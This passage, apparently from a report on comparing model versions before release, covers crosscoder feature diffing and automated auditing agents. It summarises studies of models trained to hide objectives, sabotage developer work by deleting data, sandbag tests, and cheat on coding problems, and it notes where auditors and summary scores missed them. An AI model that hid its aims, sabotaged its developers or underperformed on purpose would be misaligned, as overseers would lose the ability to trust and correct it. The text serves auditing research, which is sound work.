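- *Noisy activation.* The feature is active on texts with nothing in common, so no label could fit.
- *Incoherent splitting.* Two features divide one concept between them at an arbitrary boundary.

The first two are faults of the label, and a new label may fix them. This distinction matters for model diffing because an 80% bar discards both kinds of failure. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that features below the bar may represent real patterns that are hard to put into words.

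Incoherent splitting is more dangerous because the label check can't reveal it. If half the texts about flattery activate one feature and the other half activate another, with no meaningful difference between the halves, each feature can still have an accurate label. A developer who suppresses only one of them may see little change and conclude that that feature doesn't matter.

Agreement among several labelling models is useful evidence, but Kim and colleagues note that the models may share the same biases. A label's wording may also indicate how stable the feature is. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), GPT-5 read 100 labels from two unnamed classes, apparently features that recur when researchers retrain the dictionary and features that do not. It then sorted 100 new labels with 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who can train the dictionary only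 once might use such a classifier to decide which features to trust less.

### Testing the feature in the other model

The party-alignment feature was in Qwen's reserved partition, but that doesn't prove it is exclusive to Qwen. The exclusivity score described earlier tests this by translating the feature's direction into the other model and steering both models.

Jiralerspong and Bricken steered each model at ten strengths on three open prompts, such as "Tell me something". The judge first rated whether the feature had any clear effect in its own model, and dropped the feature if it didn't. It then compared the two models' answers, ignoring how garbled the answers became and how much steering they needed. The researchers checked 25 of the judge's ratings by hand. The party-alignment feature scored 5, the maximum.

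A shared feature can also score 5 if its direction is translated badly and so produces some other effect or none. The three prompts are another weak point, because a feature that matters only when a user is angry is unlikely to show its effect after "Tell me something", and the first filter may remove it.

The test is also a poor fit for a model update because it measures how the other model responds to the feature, not whether that model ever uses it. OpenAI's toxic persona feature, for example, worked in GPT-4o even before the harmful fine-tuning. It would probably transfer almost perfectly between the old and new versions and count as shared, so a developer who used the exclusivity score to shorten the list would have removed the most important entry.

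A high score also doesn't show whether the other model knows the concept, because "exclusive" describes only the internal direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken found many examples of this. Qwen's partition and Llama's both had features for hacking instructions, medical misinformation and attempts to get round safety rules, yet both models refused similarly when given such content. Jiralerspong and Bricken speculate that one model may use a dedicated feature where the other spreads the same work over several. A release team that finds a feature exclusive to the new version should therefore never conclude from this that only the new version is capable of the related behaviour.

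### Measuring the effect on answers

The last step examines the model's answers instead of the crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken wrote 30 questions on subjects such as Tibet, Falun Gong and the treatment of government critics, and had Qwen answer them at 17 steering strengths, from strongly suppressing the feature to strongly amplifying it. Claude rated each answer from 1 (discusses the subject openly) to 5 (obvious propaganda), with 3 for a smooth refusal. It also rated coherence, because heavy steering can turn any answer into nonsense.

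The most convincing results came from light steering. When asked about Hong Kong's democratic status, the unsteered model recited the official position. When the feature was suppressed at half of its highest natural strength, the model mentioned the 2021 electoral changes that favoured pro-Beijing candidates and the prosecution of critics under the National Security Law.

The ChatGPT-identity feature did worse on coherence ratings. GPT-OSS-20B mentioned ChatGPT reliably only at amplification strengths where its answers had already started to break down. When asked about photosynthesis under strong amplification, for example, it repeated "You are ChatGPT, a large language model" over and over. This is evidence that the feature has something to do with the model's identity, but it doesn't support any statement about what users will see.

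Even for the party-alignment feature, a release team could use the finding from the unsteered answers (strength zero), which is that Qwen tends to refuse these 30 questions or take the government's side. The steering results also show that one internal direction controls much of this behaviour, which may help the developer fix it. To assess an update, the developer would need unsteered answers from both versions, because a feature can have a strong effect under steering even if the new version uses it no more than the old one did.

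A weakness of the whole sequence is that Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the labels, checked them, picked out the concerning ones, and rated both the transfer and the final answers. Kim and colleagues describe this kind of setup as a self-referential loop, in which an error by the language model can pass every stage. If Claude tends to miss some kind of behaviour, the later steps won't correct it.

### What became of the exclusive features

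The appendix to Jiralerspong and Bricken's paper gives the numbers for all four reserved partitions. The table divides each partition into dead features (inactive for 10 million consecutive tokens), features whose labels failed the check, readable features that Claude flagged, and readable features that it did not flag. The last row is a subset of the flagged features.

| | Qwen (against Llama) | Llama (against Qwen) | DeepSeek (against GPT-OSS) | GPT-OSS (against DeepSeek) |
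|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the partition | 6,553 | 6,553 | 6,533 | 6,533 |
| Dead | 624 | 1,375 | 28 | 1 |
| Active, but label failed the check | 800 | 1,045 | 1,129 | 1,077 |
| Readable, not flagged | 4,878 | 3,782 | 5,191 | 5,179 |
| Flagged as concerning | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Reported with a clear effect under steering | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of 26,172 features, 20,093 were readable, Claude flagged 1,063, and the paper reports eight as clear behavioural findings. Most of the readable features are of no interest, which is a bigger problem than the unreadable ones. A random sample of features with the maximum exclusivity score includes ones for severe winter weather, dowries, leap years and the word "into".

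Most of the flagged features were not useful. Sexual content and violence account for 490 of the 1,063, and Jiralerspong and Bricken found that the great majority concerned safety subjects that any such model must handle. They think many are probably false positives but give no count, because nobody knows which features are truly exclusive. Their best evidence is that some features flagged as exclusive to one model closely match features flagged as exclusive to the other. Both comparisons produced such pairs on hacking, sexual content, violence, medicine, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. The political features had no such matches, since Llama had no exclusive feature for the Chinese government's positions and Qwen had none for American superiority.

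I would add one cause that they don't discuss.

The features respond to text, and the flagging prompt asks whether they relate to harmful content. If a feature is active on descriptions of assault, that may only mean that the model recognises assault, which it must do to refuse harmful requests. Flagging therefore identifies dangerous subjects more than dangerous behaviour.

Four flagged political features had readable labels but no consistent effect under steering. The Qwen features concerned the persecution of Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19, and the Llama features concerned the history of Native Americans and the portrayal of various groups as enemies of conservative values. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that these are narrower aspects of the broad features or occur alongside them. Either way, a release team can't use them, and a reviewer who stopped at the labels would have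 reported 12 findings instead of eight.

### Whether suspicion returns at the reading stage

Anthropic and its researchers describe this kind of discovery as unsupervised, which is accurate for training the crosscoder, but choosing which features to study did involve a list of behaviours. Nobody can study 20,000 readable features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude choose which ones deserved attention. Their prompt lists discrimination, racism, censorship, misalignment with human values, deception, security vulnerabilities, medical misinformation, violence, sexual content and any other concerning pattern.

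Apart from the final item, these look like the categories a targeted test suite would cover. If people can test only for risks they have already thought of, a filter built from those risks has the same limit. The search excluded the other 19,030 readable features because Claude did not classify them as sounding harmful.

Such a filter would probably have missed some past failures, because the list includes neither sycophancy nor odd verbal habits. The prompt also gives a worked example of a harmless feature, which is active on cheerful idioms such as "over the moon" and has a label about positive sentiment. This example leads the filter to discard features for gushing enthusiasm, which might be among the first signs of an update like the GPT-4o one. The filter would presumably have discarded a goblin feature too.

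But recognising a problem in a list is much easier than imagining it beforehand. Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected the copyright refusal feature, for example. None of the categories in the prompt mentions copyright, so the feature must have got through under a loose reading of "censorship" or under the final catch-all. A broad category also covers far more than a test does. Somebody can write "censorship" in a prompt without having thought of Chinese loans to poorer countries, but would need to think of them to write a test about them.

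But reviewers can fail to recognise a behaviour even when the evidence is in plain view. Claude Opus 4.6 at first overlooked the Commit0 cheating, and OpenAI's expert testers did not name the sycophancy in GPT-4o. In both cases, the reviewers seem to have needed the concept of the behaviour before they could recognise it.

One way to rely less on suspicion is to rank features by their effect. Jacob and Santiago look for a position in a text where the two versions' next-token probabilities differ strongly. For each direction $v$ in the difference dictionary, they calculate how quickly this gap would change if they added a little of $v$ to the old version:

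$$a_v = \frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p^{\text{old}}_{\lambda v} \,\|\, p^{\text{new}}\right)$$

KL is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, and $\lambda$ is the amount of $v$ added. The feature with the most negative $a_v$ does most to turn the old version into the new one at that point. In one example, the base version would have continued an inappropriate request with a quotation mark, while the chat version began a refusal with "you". Steering the base version with the top feature raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the gap between the two versions.

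This ranking doesn't use labels. However, a large effect on the next token isn't necessarily an important one, and the work was a preliminary two-week project on a small model. Jacob and Santiago also had to write prompts about role-play and uncertainty to find features for them, so the choice of text still reflected their expectations.

An experiment could test the reply directly, using several updates that each have a harmful side effect known only to the organisers. One group of reviewers would write down the tests they would run, without seeing any comparison of the versions. A second group would read the list of features, and a third would read a language model's list of differences between the two versions' answers. The organisers would count how often each group named the side effect. Some of the lists should come from comparing a model with itself, to measure how often reviewers report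 a problem that doesn't exist.

If the second group did no better than the first, the reply would fail. If the third did as well as the second, discovery would still be worthwhile but the dictionary would not. Jiralerspong and Bricken's study does not answer that question because it compared their crosscoder only with other crosscoders. The comparison by Kempf and colleagues does not answer it either, because it covered only the models' answers.

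A check that takes less work could use the existing features. A researcher could draw 300 of the 19,030 unflagged features at random, steer with each, and ask the people who trained the model whether any of the effects surprise them. Three surprises would suggest about 190 surprising features in the whole unflagged set, far more than the eight findings from the filter. No surprises would put the rate below about 1%, which could still leave up to 190 surprising features that nobody had looked at.

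## How long discovery takes and how a finding becomes a test

Critics also object that discovery takes too long for a release schedule. People write a targeted suite long before the update exists, so at release time the developer mostly just runs it. Discovery leaves much of the human work until the new version is ready, when somebody has to read a list of candidate changes and check which are real.

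### What each method costs

Comparing two versions of a model can involve training an extra tool, running both versions, reading the results and checking them. The papers mostly report the amount of computing in tokens and samples, not hours, and give little information about how long people spent reading. The crosscoder figures below come from the Llama and Qwen comparison.

| Stage | Targeted suite | Diff Mining | Averaged activations | Dedicated feature crosscoder |
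|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | None | None | None | A dictionary of 131,072 features, trained on 100 million pairs of activations |
| Running each version | About 1,140 answers to detect a rise from 2% to 4% in one behaviour | 30,000 token positions | 50,000 token positions, plus answers to 20 everyday requests | About 100 million token positions, plus answers under steering |
| Reading | One score per behaviour | A list of 100 tokens | 20 tokens for each of five positions, plus the steered answers | About 11,100 live exclusive features to label, of which a judge model flagged 602 |
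| Verifying | Rerun the tests that got worse | Question both versions about the subjects the tokens suggest | Question both versions about the subjects the tokens and answers suggest | Steer with each feature, then compare ordinary answers from both versions |

The crosscoder needs about 2,000 times as much text as averaging and 3,300 times as much as Diff Mining. Kocher and colleagues call crosscoders computationally prohibitive, which may be true for an academic group but is less convincing for a large developer. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 had received one answer of 200 tokens (an assumed length), OpenAI would have generated 100 billion tokens a week, a thousand times what the crosscoder reads from each version. Training the dictionary takes additional compute, which increases with the size of the model. Training three crosscoders, to catch features that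 a single run misses, triples that compute.

Human time is harder to get. In the earlier example, one filter cut 6,500 candidates to 342. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each, looking at the label, a few texts and some steered answers, reviewing them all takes 28.5 hours. A second filter cuts the list to 32, which takes 2 hours and 40 minutes to review, but it also removes a few of the changes that matter. Confirming a candidate takes longer because someone has to write prompts, collect answers from both model versions and check the judge's scores. At an hour each, confirming all 32 would take four working days.

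Reading time also grows with the size of the dictionary, even if the update changed very little. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of their features for each model. The same share of OpenAI's 2.1-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4o would be 105,000 features. The first filter would pass about 5,250 of them, and reading those would take more than 430 hours for one version. A second filter is therefore necessary for a large commercial model.

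### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the best-known test of how long people take to find a hidden fault. They trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases of the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts through an API, and it failed. Kocher and colleagues put the effort at tens of researcher-hours, which did not always lead to success.

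The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but each team made only one attempt, and the fourth team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The same people can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replica of the model so that others could test their own methods on it.

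These hours are a poor estimate of how long an update comparison would take, because the teams had only one model to search and nothing to compare it with. An auditor who notices an odd habit in a single model can't tell whether the suspicious training caused it or the model always had it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *AuditBench*, for which they built 56 models with hidden behaviours. The underlying model had quirks of its own, so an auditor could report a real fault that nobody had planted. Comparing the new version with the old one rules out inherited quirks. Diff Mining, which makes such a comparison, found traces of about a third of the 52 biases in a single pass over the replica.

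Ordinary updates are also easier to search because the model usually hasn't been trained to hide their side effects. GPT-4o, for example, flattered its users openly.

In other respects the exercise was easier than a release review, because the teams knew there was something to find and could stop when they had found it. A reviewer of an update does not know whether there are three important changes or none, so the hours spent depend on when the developer decides to stop. This is a reason to limit the hours in advance.

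### What automated auditors can take over

If an AI agent could do the searching, the hours would matter less, since a developer can run a hundred copies at once and each starts without knowing the answer. Anthropic tested this on the same exercise in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search over the training data found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and it tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this exercise to develop the agent, so the rate may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

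Pooling helps because if each run succeeds 13% of the time and runs are independent, at least one of ten runs succeeds 75% of the time. However, the agent that reads all ten reports still has to recognise which one is right. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) uses a similar arrangement, in which ten agents audit a model for harmful fine-tuning. An eleventh agent reads their assessments, and can look through their full transcripts and investigate further, before giving a risk score from 0 to 10.

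*AuditBench* provides a broader measurement, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russian interests or invented citations on AI safety, and further training discouraged it from admitting the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

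| What the agent had | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of test conversations by another auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus answers steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Extra evidence sometimes made the agent perform worse. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those. Agents that could request plain-text continuations themselves, without the second model, did not do so in two thirds of runs. One model cheats on impossible programming problems. A sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good clue by revealing features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

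On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the dictionary raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8. But tools that generated many varied prompts raised it to 15, and across all the models the dictionary added little. Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to use such tools better, which seems likely because Claude Haiku 4.5 is small and now old. In the meantime, a developer who gives an agent a list of crosscoder features should make it test each one in a fixed way instead of leaving the choice to the agent.

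The clearest figure for human time comes from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 written starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real release audits, had two hours to classify the five models and got all five right. Reading all the conversations at a minute each would have taken 35 hours.

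On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the signal disappeared when it averaged thousands of scores and wrote a summary. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores. One useful score was for "unprompted bizarre behaviour", which doesn't require anyone to name a fault beforehand.

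This is an encouraging answer to the time objection, but the task was narrower than open-ended discovery. Bowman knew that some models might be saboteurs and was looking for sabotage, and the models did not try to hide it. An automated auditor's starting instructions also limit what it can encounter. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the public version of the tool, which the company ran on 14 models with 111 such instructions. In *AuditBench*, the summaries that lowered the agent's score came from Petri, whose standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage.

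Models that deliberately do badly on tests are even harder to audit. Kocher and colleagues report that, in one exercise with such models, the auditing team classified one model out of five correctly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) concludes that detection is "still best performed by humans".

### How much time a release schedule leaves

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 before the end of that year. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out about seven weeks apart in spring 2026. Reading 342 candidates would take 28.5 hours, about a tenth of the 280 hours one reviewer works in seven weeks.

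That calculation is too generous, because nobody can compare the finished model with its predecessor until the developer has combined all the adjustments, partway through the interval. Suppose that leaves one working week before the launch. One reviewer would need most of the week to read the 342 candidates and would have no time to confirm anything. Four reviewers could finish the reading in a day and, if the list is short, the confirmation in another day or two. A company that releases a model to hundreds of millions of people can spare tens of hours if it has planned for them and agreed who can delay the launch. A developer that starts the search in the final week without reviewers or a decision rule will probably ship before the results arrive.

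Other discoveries take much longer than a release cycle. OpenAI, for example, needed months to trace the cause of ChatGPT's goblins. When training runs overlap, a fault that users report in one model can reach the next one before anyone understands it.

### Turning a finding into a standing test

The methods complement each other because they require very different amounts of computing and human time. A developer can start with those that need little computing and reserve human time for the differences that remain.

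1. **Screen.** Run Diff Mining on several kinds of text, average the activations, and compare the two versions' answers to a sample of real conversations. Run the same comparison of answers on the old version against itself as a control.
2. **Look further where the update justifies it.** A new reward signal or a large new dataset is a good reason to apply a dictionary, because the screens can miss changes that appear only on a few texts.
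3. **Confirm.** Rewrite each promising candidate as a statement about behaviour, collect new answers from both versions without steering, and test whether the difference holds.
4. **Write the test.** Collect prompts from the situations in which the behaviour appears, and write instructions for the judge.
5. **Set a threshold.** Decide what result would stop a release, and who makes that decision.
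6. **Keep the test.** Run it on every later version.

Suppose the comparison of answers suggests that a new version is more inclined to recommend risky investments. On fresh prompts about money, the old version recommends a reckless investment in 2% of answers and the new one in 8% (both figures are invented). By the formula given earlier, a test needs about 200 prompts per version to detect a difference of that size. A threshold of three percentage points would work well here. If both versions had a true rate of 2%, the measured rise would exceed the threshold by chance only about one time in 100, while a real rise from 2% to 8% would exceed it about nine times in ten.

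However, that threshold alone would let the behaviour become gradually more common. Three successive updates could each add three percentage points, taking the rate from 2% to 11%, and each would pass because it is compared only with the version before it. The developer should also set a fixed ceiling, such as 5%. A ceiling also catches a fault that both versions share.

The prompts should represent the situation as a whole, not just repeat the conversations in which the new version went wrong. OpenAI's challenging prompts probably had that weakness. The investment test should therefore sample ordinary questions about savings, debts and pensions, including many that the new version handled well. The developer also has to keep the prompts out of the training data, or a later model may learn the answers to the test without giving real customers better advice.

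Agents already write tests fairly well. Anthropic's second auditing agent takes a description of a behaviour, then designs, codes and runs a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models with a planted behaviour from models without it. The failures mostly involved subtle or rare behaviours, so a person should check tests for those by hand. The investigator's success rate was much lower, at 13%, which fits the view that identifying a problem is harder than measuring it afterwards.

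Some confirmed differences don't need a test. A line in the release notes would have been enough for Gemini's extra tables, for example. A developer can reserve thresholds for changes that could harm or mislead people.

### When to use each approach

Test suites for known severe hazards, such as help with building a weapon, should get priority in the testing time before a release. An ordinary sample of conversations may not contain a single request for such help, whereas designed prompts test for it directly. The suites also produce scores that a developer can compare across versions and check against a launch threshold.

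Discovery is worth the effort when training has changed something broad and the test suite covers few of the effects. An update that reweights rewards for personality is a better candidate than one that fixes a single programming error.

Comparing versions during training would relieve some of the time pressure in the final week. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intermediate stages of training. Each one can serve as the "new version" in a comparison, as in Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a change shows up halfway through, developers have time to adjust the rewards, and the checkpoint where it first appears helps them identify the cause. The finished model still needs its own comparison.

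A developer can also release the new version to a small group and compare its answers with the old version's answers to the same prompts. Unlike OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, this would compare the answers themselves instead of users' reactions to them. A limited release supplies many prompts without anyone having to choose them. One percent of 500 million weekly users is five million people. If each received one answer, that would be about 100 times the 48,000 answers needed to detect the early rise in goblins. But these users would also be the first exposed to any other changes, so the version should pass its tests for severe hazards before any of them receive it.
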